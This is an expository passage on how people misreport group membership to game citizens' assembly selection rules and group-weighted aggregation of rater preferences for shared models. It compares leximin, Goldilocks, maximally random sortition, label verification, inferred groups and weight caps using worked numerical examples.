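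Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies*, give an example based on a real pool of volunteers. A ten-person panel on climate policy reserves two seats for people less concerned about climate change and eight for people more concerned, in line with the population. Of 100 volunteers, only four are less concerned. A volunteer from the more concerned group who answers honestly has an 8 in 96 chance of a seat, or about 8 percent. If they claim to be less concerned, they compete with four others for two seats, and their chance rises to 40 percent. The lie may also give the more concerned group an extra seat.

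A fixed number of panel seats shared among a group's few volunteers works like a fixed weight shared among few raters. Flanigan and colleagues point out that no algorithm can completely remove the incentive to misreport one's group, because if some groups volunteer less often than others and the panel must still reflect the population, members of those groups need a better chance of selection.

They measure manipulation in three ways: how much a group of liars can raise one member's chance of selection, how much they can change an outsider's chance, and how many seats they can expect to take from another group. For these measures, they assume that lying carries no penalty and that liars know the algorithm and everyone's true features.

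They find that leximin, a widely used selection rule, is highly manipulable. Leximin makes the lowest chance of selection among volunteers as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Suppose half of a panel must have a degree and half must support a certain policy. Most volunteers are graduates who oppose the policy, and none are non-graduates who support it. Each graduate opponent on the panel would have to be balanced by a non-graduate supporter, so none can get a seat. If one graduate opponent pretends to be a non-graduate supporter, the other graduate opponents can be selected, but only on panels that include the liar. Leximin therefore selects the liar with certainty, because this raises the others' chances the most.

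Leximin doesn't limit the highest chances of selection, so Flanigan and colleagues study rules that keep all the chances close to the average. These rules use a penalty with an exponent p, which weighs large deviations more heavily as p grows. For a panel of k people and a pool of n, they prove that the most a liar can gain in selection probability shrinks in proportion to k/n^(1−1/p), assuming the pool contains enough people of the types needed to fill the panel. As p grows, this rate approaches k/n, and no rule in the class they study can make the maximum gain shrink faster.

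The researchers tested the rules on eight real pools, enlarged by copying every volunteer several times. In one test, a simulated volunteer lied by claiming the most under-represented value of every feature, which requires only a rough idea of who tends to volunteer. This strategy remained highly effective in large pools under leximin, but under the rules that penalize high chances of selection, the gain fell quickly as pools grew. The researchers expect that even doubling the pools used in practice would help substantially. However, in every dataset, the two penalty rules they tested gave at least one volunteer no chance of selection.

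Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, address that flaw with a rule called Goldilocks, which minimizes

(highest chance / average chance) + (average chance / lowest chance)

If every type of volunteer is common enough, a coalition of c liars in a pool of n can raise a member's chance of being selected by at most an amount proportional to √c/n. Under leximin, the gain can be proportional to c/n. Suppose one percent of volunteers lie, and the pool grows from 100 to 10,000. Ignoring constants, c/n stays at 0.01, while √c/n falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

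On seven of nine real pools, Goldilocks came within 10 percent of both the highest achievable minimum chance of selection and the lowest achievable maximum chance. But in four of the nine, the quotas guaranteed that someone would be selected under any algorithm. This can happen when a quota reserves a seat for a type of person and only one volunteer claims to be that type.

de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, propose a rule that is easier to explain. It has the same effect as drawing a panel at random, checking whether it meets the quotas, and drawing again until one does. Under assumptions equivalent to those of Flanigan and colleagues, they prove that it limits all three kinds of manipulation as well as possible. Their proof also covers quotas that every panel must meet exactly as written, whereas the earlier one covers quotas met on average. Their algorithm could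 sample panels for 78 of 86 real selection problems and failed only on those with unusually many quotas.

Baharav and Flanigan also report what organizers told them about people who lie. These people usually seem to want a seat for themselves or for their side, and they tend to claim membership of more marginalized groups, which are usually short of volunteers. They lie most about identities that are hard to check or challenge, and they seem to act alone. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that people find the lies that help them without studying the algorithm.

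More participants make each lie less valuable for raters too. With 900 raters in one group and 100 in the other, a single majority rater who switches controls 0.5 percent of the result, compared with 4.5 percent with 90 and 10. But a large pool does little to protect the smaller group if many raters lie anyway. If one in nine majority raters switches, the system still gives 2.5 examples instead of 5.

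### Overstating a group's size

When organizations share a model, a representative may report how many members each group has. Sun and colleagues call overstating this number a naive strategy because it requires no knowledge of the other groups. They tested it on the same pairs of groups as in their Llama 2 tests of exaggerated preferences, with group sizes of three and seven, five and five, or seven and three. Without charges, a group that inflated its size got a model it liked better.

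In the earlier example of two equal groups, the first group values answer X at 1 and Y at 0.5, and the second values X at 0.5 and Y at 1. If each group has one member but the first claims to have three, the system gives X 73 percent of the time instead of 50. The first group's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.87, and the second's falls to 0.63.

Under Sun and colleagues' payment rule, misreporting would raise the first group's charge from 0.03 to 0.26. After paying, the group would have 0.61, compared with 0.72 if it were honest.

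A developer could instead give every group the same weight, regardless of size. Raters would then gain nothing by overstating how many members their group has, but they could gain by splitting it. If the 90 raters who want no examples registered as two groups of 45, their side would have two-thirds of the weight instead of half.

### Checking labels, inferring groups and capping weights

The most direct remedy is to verify what people declare. A developer can check an age or an employer against documents, but not a political opinion. Organizers of assemblies say that people lie most about attributes like political opinion.

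Replacing a group label that can't be checked with one that can may not work either. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) compares simulated panels of 20 to 80 people under different quotas. Quotas for demographics and party did not reliably make panels reflect how concerned people were about the issue. Only a quota for concern itself did so, and that quota depends on self-reports.

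Verifying group membership can also burden the people it is supposed to protect. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) study applicants who can improve their apparent qualifications at a cost, as when students pay for test preparation. If one group can do this at lower cost, the best single standard accepts some unqualified members of that group and rejects some qualified members of the other. Subsidizing the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off. These applicants change their apparent qualifications rather than the group they report, but an identity check could cause a similar problem if members of a small group often lack the right documents and determined liars can get forged ones.

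Developers can also ignore declared labels and infer groups from comparisons. To join the smaller group, a majority rater then has to make false comparisons, which partly support what that group wants. In the example with groups of 90 and 10 raters, least-squares clustering puts a lone liar in the smaller group only if they appear to want at least 4.9 examples. The system then gives 4.8 examples, so the liar achieves about half as much as they would with a false label. But people who share a nationality or a disability may not share preferences, so a developer who wants to protect them as a group can't rely on similar choices to find them.

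Another option is to cap each rater's weight, say, at three times the average. With 100 raters, the ten in the smaller group then get 3 percent each, or 30 percent together, and the system gives 3 examples. If a majority rater joins them, that rater also gets 3 percent, but the extra weight comes from the rest of the majority. The ten keep their 30 percent, so the system still gives 3.

| Method | Everyone is honest | One majority rater lies | Ten majority raters lie |
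|---|---|---|---|
| Equal group weights, declared labels | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Equal group weights, inferred groups | 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Declared labels, weight capped at three times the average | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Every rater counts equally | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cap removes the gain for a lone liar who agrees with the rest of the majority. A majority rater with unusual views can still benefit, because switching groups raises their weight from 0.8 to 3 percent. The smaller group also loses two examples per answer under the cap, even when nobody lies. A lower cap reduces the gain from false labels, but it also brings the system closer to counting every rater equally, which group weights were supposed to prevent.
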